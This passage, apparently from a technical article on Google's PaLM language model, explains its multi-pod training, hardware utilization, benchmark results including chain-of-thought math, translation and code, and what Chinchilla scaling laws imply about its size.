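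V is the amount of data in one batch's vectors. The two layouts take the same time on 16 chips. On 256 chips, cutting along both sides takes a quarter as long as the other layout.

The chips in a pod form a three-dimensional grid. According to Jouppi and colleagues, engineers usually assign data parallelism to one dimension of the grid and the two directions of model parallelism to the other two. On a 12 × 16 × 16 grid, a common shape for 3,072 chips, that would give 12 copies of the model, each spread across 256 chips.

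One step of training across two pods then runs as follows:

1. Each pod takes half of a batch of text and divides it among its copies of the model.
2. The chips that share a copy run the forward pass together, layer by layer, and compute the loss.
3. They run the backward pass in the opposite order, which gives each chip the gradients for its own piece of the parameters.
4. The copies within the pod add up their gradients over the pod's dedicated network.
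5. The pods send each other their totals over the datacenter network.
6. Each pod combines the two totals and adjusts its parameters. Both pods started with the same parameters and made the same adjustment, so they still match, and the next step can begin.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one larger machine had processed the whole batch. For example, if one half of a batch has an average gradient of 2 for some parameter and the other half has 4, the average for the whole batch is 3.

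Google used only data parallelism between the pods because it needs the slow network just once per step. Splitting each layer over both pods would have required the slow network in all 118 layers, in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Pathways started the work in both pods and managed the transfers between them.

### Tests on two islands

Barham and colleagues had tested this arrangement on smaller decoder-only transformers, with 64 billion and 136 billion parameters. They compared training speed on two islands of TPUs with training speed on a single island with the same total number of chips.

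| Model | TPUs in each island | Data exchanged between islands |
|---|---|---|
| 64 billion parameters | 512 | 457 GB |
| 136 billion parameters | 1,024 | 1,030 GB |

Training on two islands was about 97% as fast as on one, with a reported figure of 97.2% for the smaller model. The exchange between islands took little time because all the hosts took part at once, each sending only its own share. With four TPUs per host, the smaller test had 128 pairs of hosts, and each pair exchanged about 3.6 gigabytes.

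Both tests moved between 7 and 8 bytes per parameter. At that rate, PaLM's pods would have exchanged about 4 terabytes per step, roughly four times as much as in the larger test. But PaLM had 768 pairs of hosts to share this traffic, so each pair would have carried about 5 gigabytes, compared with 4 in the larger test. The tests therefore make it plausible that PaLM lost only a few percent to the slow network, although neither used a model that large.

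They also used pipeline parallelism to train the 3-billion-parameter model across islands, with different layers on different islands. Four islands of 32 TPU cores each processed 131,400 tokens per second, the same rate as one island of 128 cores. The islands sent data to one another while computing, so the transfers added no time.

No single TPU v4 pod has the 6,144 chips used to train PaLM, so Google had to either connect pods over the datacenter network or accept a slower run.

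### How much of the chips' speed the run used

Narang and Chowdhery reported a hardware utilization of 57.8% for PaLM, the highest at the time for a language model of that scale. Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that a program achieves. A TPU v4 can perform 275 trillion operations per second, so 6,144 of them have a top speed of 1.69 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

Hardware utilization includes operations that repeat earlier work. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so engineers often discard many of them and recompute them later. Model utilization excludes this recomputation because it counts only the operations the model itself requires. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) uses both measures, with definitions similar to PaLM's.

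Repeating the whole forward pass raises the usual six floating-point operations per parameter per token to eight, which makes model utilization three-quarters of hardware utilization. A Google benchmarking paper on TPU v4 reports a model utilization of 46% for PaLM, about four-fifths of the 57.8% hardware utilization. By these figures, the chips did about 26% more arithmetic than the model required.

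A month after PaLM, the paper on recomputation showed that engineers could avoid much of this extra work. Repeating only a small part of the forward pass cut the time per step for a model with 530 billion parameters from 49.05 to 37.83 seconds. Model utilization reached 56.0%, and hardware utilization was only one percentage point higher.

### How long the run took

Model utilization makes it possible to estimate the length of the run. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), which follows PaLM's method, gives the number of tokens that a machine could process per second at its top speed as

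R = P / (6N + 12LHQT)

P is the top speed, N the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of heads, Q the length of a query vector and T the length of the text in tokens. The second term covers the comparisons between queries and keys. With PaLM's dimensions and texts of 2,048 tokens, it adds about 1% to the first.

The machine processed about 237,000 tokens per second, 46% of the roughly 516,000 it would have processed at top speed. At that rate, training on 780 billion tokens took 38 days.

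Jouppi and colleagues write that PaLM sustained 57.8% of top speed over 50 days. At that rate, the chips would have performed about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 50 days. Training needed 2.5 × 10²⁴, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴ including repeated work. The 57.8% is therefore probably the speed while training was running normally, with the remaining 12 days or so going to interruptions, restarts and other work. Useful arithmetic averaged about 35% of top speed over the full 50 days.

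### Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG

The same calculation works for the two large dense models that came out shortly before PaLM, using their model utilization from the benchmarking paper and the chips' top speeds from Jouppi and colleagues.

| Model | Chips | Top speed (FLOP/s) | Model utilization | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated days at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 32% | 5.0 × 10²³ | 36 |
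| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 NVIDIA A100 | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 30% | 8.6 × 10²³ | 47 |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 46% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 38 |

PaLM needed almost three times as much compute as Megatron-Turing NLG, but by this estimate its run was nine days shorter. This was mainly because its larger machine had 2.4 times the top speed, though the run also used about one and a half times as large a share of that speed.

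Megatron-Turing NLG also divided its work differently, using pipeline parallelism across clusters of GPUs. Narang and Chowdhery attribute PaLM's high utilization to its parallel layers and how it divided the work. Changing the layout alone can make a model run much faster. Jouppi and colleagues describe a language model on 512 chips that ran 2.3 times as fast after an automated search replaced a novice's layout. For GPT-3, the search found a layout 1.2 times as fast as an expert's.

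Comparing utilization between different kinds of chip can mislead, because a chip's top speed is a poor guide to its actual speed. Jouppi and colleagues found that the A100 has a top speed 13% higher than the TPU v4's, yet the TPU v4 was 1.15 to 1.67 times as fast on two standard tests with about the same number of chips. A chip with a lower advertised top speed can more easily reach a high percentage of it.

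Utilization has not risen steadily since 2022. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model utilization of 21% for the main stage of training on NVIDIA B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. But each B300 has a top speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second, so at 21% it does about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with about 126 trillion for a TPU v4 in PaLM's run.

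### Pathways after PaLM

Google divided the training work for Gemini as it had for PaLM, but across several datacenters. According to its December 2023 technical report, the largest model, Gemini Ultra, was trained on TPU v4 pods at more than one site, with model parallelism inside each pod and data parallelism between pods. A single Python program controlled the run through JAX and Pathways.

Interruptions became a larger problem with so many chips, so Google kept spare copies of the model's current state in the chips' memory. A run could then recover from a failure without reloading a saved version from disk. According to the Gemini report, this raised the share of time spent on useful new training steps from 85% to 97% on the largest job.

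By 2025 the pods had grown. Google trained the Gemini 2.5 models on several pods of 8,960 newer TPUs each, again in more than one datacenter. That April it also began offering Pathways to its cloud customers, about a year and a half before the general release.

Other companies have begun training across sites, using different hardware. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so that chips in both places could work on the same training job. Connections between distant sites are slower than those inside a building, which favors methods that, like PaLM's, seldom use them.

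## What the few-shot tests showed

Google's researchers tested PaLM on hundreds of tasks, mostly by prompting it. In April 2022 it had the best few-shot score of any language model on most of them. Some leads were large and others were under a point. The best-known result, on school mathematics, depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the prompt.

### English-language tests

Narang and Chowdhery counted PaLM's 28 wins on 29 tests against the few-shot scores of earlier large models, so the count excludes systems fine-tuned for a single test. The earlier models were GPT-3, Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG, GLaM, LaMDA (a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters) and Chinchilla (a 70-billion-parameter model from Hoffmann and colleagues). The tests included factual questions, sentence completion, reading comprehension and common sense.

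Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, the paper on Meta's first LLaMA models, collected published scores for PaLM and its rivals. These are some of them, in percent correct:

| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 14.6 | 27.6 | 39.6 |
| MMLU | 5 | 43.9 | 60.0 | 67.5 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 69.3 |
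| RACE (high school) | 0 | 45.5 | – | – | 42.3 | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| WinoGrande | 0 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 74.9 | – | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| PIQA | 0 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 | – | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 57.6 | – | – | – | 50.4 | 53.4 |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, and the smallest PaLM scored about as well as random guessing would. RACE comes from English exams for Chinese school students. WinoGrande and PIQA test common sense.

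PaLM's lead over the next model varied by benchmark, from 6.2 points on WinoGrande to 4.1 on Natural Questions, 1.8 on MMLU and 0.5 on PIQA. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, GPT-3 did better than PaLM when neither was given examples. The benefit of size also varied. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 15.6 points on MMLU but only 1.6 on the high-school part of RACE.

Against the fine-tuned systems that Brown and colleagues had used for comparison, PaLM's score on Natural Questions falls between T5's 36.6% and RAG's 44.5%.

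### BIG-bench

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) is a collection of tests for language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed its 204 tasks, which include biology and physics problems, logic puzzles and questions about social bias. Narang and Chowdhery averaged the scores of PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla over 58 tasks for which they had results from all three models.

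PaLM's average rose with size in what they called a log-linear way, which means roughly

average score ≈ a + b × log(parameters)

where a and b are constants. Under this formula, multiplying the size by the same factor always adds the same number of points. PaLM's two steps up in size were about equally large in this sense, so they should bring similar gains. Narang and Chowdhery concluded that the benefits of scale had not yet levelled off. But the formula also means that each further gain of the same size takes eight or nine times as much compute as the last, and three models are not many points from which to judge the shape of a curve.

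With five examples per prompt, PaLM 540B had a higher average score on 58 BIG-bench tasks than the experts the organizers recruited to check the tasks and provide a human score. The best experts may still have scored higher than PaLM. A model can also fail many tasks and still have a high average. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues noted dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest PaLM and GPT-3 models did no better than chance.

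Suzgun and colleagues turned such failures into a test of their own in 2022. Their BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of 23 tasks, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules by which they chose it. They dropped every task that had

- more than three subtasks
- fewer than 103 examples
- no human score for comparison
- a scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match
- a model that had already beaten the average human rater.

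On the 23 tasks that were left, neither GPT-3 nor PaLM could beat the average rater when asked for the answer directly. This is consistent with the result on the 58 tasks, since a model can lose on many tasks and still have the higher average if it wins the others by enough. It does show that "above the average human on BIG-bench" described an average over tasks the model won and tasks it lost. The subset is biased against the models, because Suzgun and colleagues kept only tasks on which every model had fallen short. Some of the 23 also leave little room to score above chance, since the Boolean expressions and causal judgement tasks have only two options per question.

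The announcement also showed PaLM guessing films from emoji, naming synonyms and telling cause from effect after a single example, and explaining original jokes after two. Google's staff picked these demonstrations, so they show what PaLM could do at its best but don't indicate how often it succeeded.

### Mathematics and chain-of-thought prompting

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take several steps of simple arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* because large models kept failing at this kind of reasoning. In their method, one model writes many candidate solutions to a problem, a second model called a verifier ranks them, and the top-ranked solution is submitted. With 7,500 training problems, a verifier and a calculator, GPT-3 reached 55% accuracy.

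PaLM reached 58% with a prompt containing eight solved problems. The prompt used a method that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each example in an ordinary few-shot prompt gives a problem and its answer, and a chain-of-thought prompt adds the steps in between. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given a new problem, the model continues the pattern and writes out its own steps.

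Another of their problems shows what the steps are good for. Tracy has a wire 4 feet long and cuts it into pieces 6 inches long. How many pieces does she get? PaLM 540B solved it in two steps:

1. The wire is 4 × 12 = 48 inches long.
2. Cutting it into 6-inch pieces gives 48 / 6 = 8 pieces.

PaLM 62B also wrote out its reasoning, but it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, having never converted feet to inches.

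Each token PaLM 540B generates becomes part of its input, so 48 was already in the input when the model had to produce the 8. Without written steps, it would have had to do both the conversion and the division in a single prediction.

Wei and colleagues tested all three sizes of PaLM on five sets of math problems, with eight examples per prompt, or four for AQuA. Each cell shows the percentage correct without written steps, then the percentage with them.

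| Test | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Best earlier fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.9 → 4.1 | 9.6 → 29.9 | 17.9 → 56.9 | 55 |
| SVAMP | 15.1 → 16.8 | 48.2 → 46.7 | 69.4 → 79.0 | 57.4 |
| ASDiv | 23.7 → 25.2 | 58.7 → 61.9 | 72.1 → 73.9 | 75.3 |
| AQuA | 19.3 → 21.7 | 25.6 → 22.4 | 25.2 → 35.8 | 37.9 |
| MAWPS | 26.2 → 30.5 | 61.8 → 80.3 | 79.2 → 93.3 | 88.4 |

On GSM8K, the written steps tripled the largest model's score but did not improve the smallest model's. Without the steps, all three models scored close to 20% on AQuA, which is what guessing would give on its five-option questions.

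The gain from written steps depends on how many operations a problem takes. On the part of MAWPS whose problems take one operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without written steps. On MultiArith, another part of MAWPS, whose problems take several operations, written steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

PaLM narrowly beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier on GSM8K. PaLM's score rose from 56.9% to 58.6% when Wei and colleagues had a separate program redo the arithmetic in its solutions, and the announced 58% is closer to the second figure. The second figure is also the fairer one to compare, because GPT-3 had a calculator too. But the test set has only a little over a thousand problems, so the standard error of a score near 57% is about 1.6 points, and a three-point lead could easily be partly luck. The difference in labelled data is more impressive, since PaLM used eight examples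 and GPT-3 used 7,500. But PaLM is also a much larger model, so the result cannot show that prompting is a better method than fine-tuning with a verifier.

PaLM soon lost its lead on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues gave the same eight examples to a newer OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, which solved 63.1% of the problems without a calculator.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the content of the written steps matters, and it has to come before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations on LaMDA, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompts. To check whether the model simply benefits from producing more tokens, they had it write a row of dots before the answer, and it scored 6.4%. To check whether the examples just remind it of relevant facts, they had it write the reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. Writing only an equation gave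 5.4%. On PaLM 540B, too, none of these variations brought a benefit comparable to that of full written steps.

It is harder to establish whether the written steps are the reasoning that produced the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found sound logic in nearly all. They pointed out that a wrong argument seldom reaches the right number by chance, but is much more likely to reach the right answer on a multiple-choice question. They left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

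Chain-of-thought prompts also raised PaLM's scores on tests of common sense. Two of these tests came from BIG-bench and used prompts with ten examples. PaLM 540B rose from 49.0% to 65.3% on questions about dates, and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A sports enthusiast working without aids had scored 84% on the sport test. With chain-of-thought prompts, the 8B and 62B models scored 13.1% and 44.7% on dates, and 75.2% and 93.6% on sport. PaLM 540B gained less than two points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test whose questions mostly need one piece of background knowledge.

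PaLM still did poorly on harder mathematics. On MATH, a set of middle- and high-school problems, Touvron and colleagues list scores of 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8% for its three sizes. Google then trained PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematics to make Minerva. The largest Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH and 68.5% on GSM8K. It had as many parameters as the largest PaLM, so the gain came from the additional training. When the researchers had it solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, the scores rose to 50.3% and 78.5%.

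### Translation and other languages

PaLM could translate even though its developers had not deliberately included translated texts in its training data. The original results suggested that it could rival systems built for translation, at least on some older tests. Vilar, Freitag and colleagues (2022), also at Google, checked this in *Prompting PaLM for Translation* with newer test sentences and human judges. They gave PaLM five translated sentences as examples and compared it with Google Translate and the best 2021 entries in WMT, an annual translation competition.

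Professional translators marked the errors in each system's output. A major error cost 5 points and most minor errors cost 1, so a lower score is better:

| Direction | PaLM 540B, five examples | Google Translate | Best WMT 2021 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.18 |
| German to English | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| English to Chinese | 3.24 | 3.23 | 2.47 |
| Chinese to English | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.11 |

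PaLM translated worse than the specialized systems in every translation direction, though its gap to Google Translate was statistically significant only from Chinese to English. PaLM's translations read about as fluently as those of the specialized systems, but it left things out far more often. From German to English, the judges found 51 major omissions in PaLM's output and 19 in the competition winner's. PaLM also sometimes added things. In a sentence about North Korea sealing off a major city, it gave the city 300,000 inhabitants, a number not in the German original.

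The choice of examples also affected translation quality. From German to English, PaLM scored 1.92 (lower is better) with examples from a small, clean collection and 2.38 with examples from a huge collection of web text. Searching for examples that resembled the sentence to be translated gave a worse score, 3.03, because the search sometimes retrieved pairs whose sentences did not match, and PaLM then made up content.

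*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) extended the mathematics tests to other languages. Professional translators put 250 GSM8K problems into ten languages, from German to Telugu, and PaLM received six solved examples in the language of the question. Averaged over these languages and English, PaLM 540B solved 18.6% of the problems when it answered directly and 48.1% when it wrote out the steps in the same language. The 8B and 62B models averaged 4.0% and 20.0% with written steps. Writing the steps in English raised the largest model's average to 51.3%, and translating the problem into English first raised it to 55.0%.

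These scores depended surprisingly little on how much text in each language PaLM was trained on. Swahili made up 0.005% of the training text (about 39 million tokens) and French 3.3% (about 26 billion), yet PaLM solved 44.4% of the problems in Swahili and 51.2% in French when it wrote the steps in English. Thai made up 0.04% of the text, but PaLM did better in Thai than in French when it wrote the steps in the language of the question. Each score rests on 250 problems, so differences of a few points between languages mean little, but the pattern suggests that PaLM could apply in one language what it had mostly learned in another.

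PaLM also set a record on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect in eleven languages with two options per question. Given four examples with reasoning written in English, it scored 89.9%, compared with 76.1% for the best earlier system and 97.6% for people. It scored lowest in Quechua, at 66.8%.

### Code

Google reported that PaLM's few-shot programming results were on a par with those of Codex 12B, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model fine-tuned for programming, although PaLM was trained on 50 times less Python. Narang and Chowdhery attributed this to larger models learning more from each example, because they can draw on other programming languages and on ordinary text. The explanation is plausible, but the factor of 50 counts only Python. PaLM was also trained on tens of billions of tokens of other code, and it has 45 times as many parameters as Codex 12B.

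Code generation is usually scored by the share of problems for which the model's first program passes a set of tests. On HumanEval, which gives the model a description of a Python function and no solved examples, PaLM scored about 4% at 8 billion parameters, 15.9% at 62 billion and 26.2% at 540 billion. On MBPP, a similar test with three solved examples, it scored about 5%, 21.4% and 36.8%. With 100 attempts per problem, PaLM 540B solved 76.2% of HumanEval, so a user who can check many programs automatically can solve far more problems.

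Some of the code results in Google's announcement come from PaLM-Coder, a version of PaLM 540B fine-tuned on Python. Fine-tuning raised the model's first-attempt score on HumanEval to 36%. PaLM-Coder also scored 82.1% on DeepFix, where the task is to repair C programs that do not compile, against 71.7% for the best earlier system. The DeepFix score measures whether the repaired program compiles, and a program that compiles can still give wrong answers.

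### How fair the comparisons were

PaLM and its rivals differ in training text as well as size. Touvron and colleagues suspected that training on books matters for MMLU. Their largest model scored six points below PaLM on it and was trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, against up to 2 terabytes of books for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. They thought the same difference might explain why Gopher is far ahead of GPT-3 on MMLU but about level with it on other tests. If they are right, part of PaLM's lead over GPT-3 on MMLU comes from the books in its training data.

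The models' prompts also differed. In the multilingual mathematics test, PaLM always got six solved examples, but GPT-3's vocabulary broke some scripts into so many pieces that only one example fitted into its input in Russian, Thai, Telugu and Bengali. This difference does not explain PaLM's higher score, because PaLM still averaged 38.9% with a single example, compared with 26.4% for GPT-3. The wording of a prompt can matter more than the number of examples. When three people independently wrote the reasoning for the same GSM8K examples, LaMDA's score ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%, depending on whose version was used. On a toy task about coin flips, the same kind of change lowered its score from 99.6% to 71.4%.

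Wei and colleagues report that PaLM 62B scored 29.9% on GSM8K with written reasoning steps, while Touvron and colleagues report 33.0%. This 3.1-point difference is as large as several of PaLM's leads over other models.

A more serious worry is contamination, the leak of test material into the training text, which had also affected GPT-3. Vilar and colleagues checked the translation tests for it by searching PaLM's training text for runs of 15 tokens from the correct translations. Only 69.2% of the sentences in a 2014 French-to-English test were free of such overlap, and 80.3% in a 2016 German-to-English test. In the 2021 tests used for their main comparison, the figure was at least 97.9%.

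The overlap between training and test data had little effect on PaLM's translation scores. PaLM scored 54.9 on the contaminated German sentences and 43.5 on the clean ones, by BLEU, which measures how closely the words match a correct translation. Google Translate, which as far as Vilar and colleagues know had not trained on these sentences, showed a similar drop, from 55.3 to 45.5, because the contaminated sentences were easier. When the researchers allowed for that, the overlap had changed the gap between the two systems by at most 0.7 points. This doesn't rule out an effect on GSM8K, where a model could answer a question correctly by memorizing a single number.

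The human scores also came from different groups. Those on BIG-bench came from experts, while on GSM8K Narang and Chowdhery compared PaLM's 58% with the 60% scored by children aged 9 to 12. PaLM therefore scored above the average expert on BIG-bench and slightly below the average schoolchild on GSM8K, which reflects the choice of tasks more than any general level of ability.

### GSM8K and BIG-bench in 2026

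Much smaller models beat PaLM's GSM8K score within two years. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, about 1/400 of PaLM's size, that scored 68.2%, and over 80% with a verifier. Its developers had fine-tuned it on school problems and Python solutions that GPT-3.5, a larger model, had written. The result is little evidence of what a small model can do from a prompt alone, but it meant that GSM8K was no longer a useful measure of how large a model has to be.

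BIG-Bench Hard remained a useful test somewhat longer. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes it and the original BIG-Bench as de facto standard tests of general reasoning for several years, and introduces a harder successor for the leading models. The new tasks have longer inputs, need more steps and are harder to solve by guessing or using shortcuts.

Researchers in 2026 still use the older tests for other purposes. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers changed the internal activity of six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google to make them reason step by step, and measured the effect on GSM8K and on a BIG-Bench Hard task about putting three objects in order.

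## How much of the gain came from size

PaLM's lead over earlier models could come from its training text, design or training method as well as its size. In March 2022, shortly before Google announced PaLM, DeepMind published a formula that estimates how much a model gains from its size and how much from its training text.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they varied model size at each of nine fixed levels of training compute, so larger models got less text. At every level, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, and models larger than that had seen too little text. As compute rose, the best size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate.

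Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into parameters. Part of their disagreement with Hoffmann and colleagues came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which engineers usually lower toward the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for all their models. A model that stops partway through its schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends when training does, and Hoffmann and colleagues think this helped bias the earlier advice toward large models. They also tested the two recommendations directly by training a model for each with 10²¹ FLOP. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, reached a lower loss than the model with 4.7 billion, which followed the earlier law.

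The full-scale test was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used about as much compute as that of Gopher, which has four times the parameters but trained on about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU and averaged 65.1% on 62 BIG-bench tasks, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. The two models share an architecture and most of their data sources, so this is close to a controlled experiment, but Chinchilla also used a newer version of the Adam training method and kept a more precise copy of its parameters. In a trial with 680-million-parameter models, the newer setup clearly beat Gopher's, so part of the gap is due to the training method.

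Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the losses of their models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor, which training cannot remove. The N term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss due to limited training. Their sum is the reducible loss.

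### PaLM was short of text

For PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, the terms are

- size: 406.4 / (5.4 × 10¹¹)^0.34 ≈ 0.04
- text: 410.7 / (7.8 × 10¹¹)^0.28 ≈ 0.19

PaLM's reducible loss is about 0.23, and four-fifths of it comes from its limited training text. Doubling the text would lower the loss by 0.034, while doubling the parameters would lower it by only 0.009, although either change doubles the compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on 780 billion tokens would have a reducible loss of 0.19.

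The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter, and PaLM had 1.4. Under the rule, a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP to train. PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore train a model with about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss would be 0.07 + 0.13 = 0.20, so by this formula Google could have trained a better model, about a quarter of the size, with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a 520-billion-parameter model would need 11 trillion tokens, 14 times what PaLM got, for that size to be the best use of its training compute.

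The formula itself had mistakes in it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted them again. They found that the published exponents were rounded too coarsely and that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Taken literally, the 2022 formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and that their other two methods supported. The refitted version is

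L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

and its optimum is close to 20. The two versions compare as follows, with the size term first and the text term second:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss, 2022 formula | Reducible loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 0.09 + 0.19 = 0.28 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| PaLM 540B | 540 billion | 780 billion | 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
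| Hypothetical, same compute as PaLM 540B | 145 billion | 2.9 trillion | 0.07 + 0.13 = 0.20 | 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 |

Under the refit, PaLM still has too little training text for its size, but the penalty is only about a third as large. Growing from 62 to 540 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.045 under both fits, so the extra size did help, but it took almost nine times the compute.

The rule of 20 has held up better than the formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that parameter counts in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' listed dimensions. They repeated the fit with three different counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time.

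These loss predictions extrapolate a long way, because the largest model in the fit had a thirtieth of PaLM's parameters. DeepMind's text and vocabulary also differed from Google's. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as their training data is the same. PaLM and Chinchilla were trained on different data, so a small difference in their predicted losses is weak evidence of which one scores higher on a benchmark.

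### More text at about the same size

Google did test the effect of more text, on the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, by training a copy for longer. Touvron and colleagues list its scores alongside those of the other PaLM models and their own LLaMA 65B, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21 per parameter. All figures are percentages:

| Test | PaLM 62B | PaLM 62B, trained longer | LLaMA 65B | PaLM 540B |
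|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 15.9 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| MBPP (code) | 21.4 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 36.8 |
| MMLU | 55.1 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.7 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| WinoGrande | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| BoolQ | 84.8 | 83.9 | 85.3 | 88.0 |

(Touvron and colleagues also give 53.7 for the original PaLM 62B on MMLU. The table has the figure they print next to the longer run.)

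Longer training closed three-quarters of the gap to PaLM 540B on HumanEval, about half of it on MMLU, and none of it on WinoGrande or BoolQ. Of all the comparisons with PaLM, this one comes nearest to isolating the amount of training, since the architecture and size stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because some of the additional text repeated earlier text, which teaches a model less than new text does.

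LLaMA 65B has about an eighth of PaLM's parameters and was trained with about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a quarter of PaLM's compute. It beat PaLM on most of the common-sense tests, including OpenBookQA by nearly seven points (60.2% against 53.4%). The two were level on Natural Questions, and PaLM led on MMLU and on GSM8K (56.5% against 50.9%). Size seems to matter most on WinoGrande, where all three of the models near 65 billion parameters scored 77.0%.

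The LLaMA result is strong evidence that PaLM's scores on common sense and factual recall did not require 540 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the training text, because Meta used only public data, filtered it differently and had far fewer books than Google. LLaMA's wins could come from better web text, and its losses from having fewer books. LLaMA also borrowed some of PaLM's design, including its gated feed-forward layers.

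In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM 62B did better than chance, while LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored close to chance. PaLM 62B also used less training compute than either. It trained on 2.6 times as many tokens as GPT-3, which fits the Chinchilla account, but Wei and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as PaLM's larger share of code and multilingual text compared with LaMDA, or the way it splits numbers into digits. They write that no one had tested these differences one at a time because it would cost too much.

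### Changing how the model trains

A few months after PaLM, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reported that Google researchers had improved the finished PaLM 540B by training it on another 1.3 billion tokens from the same sources. This added 0.16% to the compute and took about five days on 512 chips. PaLM's original training had only taught it to predict the next token from the tokens before it. In half of the new examples, the model processed the first part of a text in both directions and then continued it, and in the other half it filled in gaps of various lengths.

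The result, called U-PaLM, beat PaLM on 21 of 26 standard tests and on 19 of 21 difficult BIG-bench tasks. A copy of PaLM from the middle of its training run, which had used about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, matched the finished PaLM after the same treatment. The finished PaLM had used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The most striking result comes from Navigate, a BIG-bench task in which the model reads a list of walking instructions ("Turn right. Take 6 steps.") and decides whether they lead back to the start. PaLM 540B scored 55.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and U-PaLM 540B scored 67.0%. Even the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM did better than the original PaLM 540B. Tay and colleagues think that reading the instructions in both directions suits the task, which would mean that the kind of training mattered more here than size.

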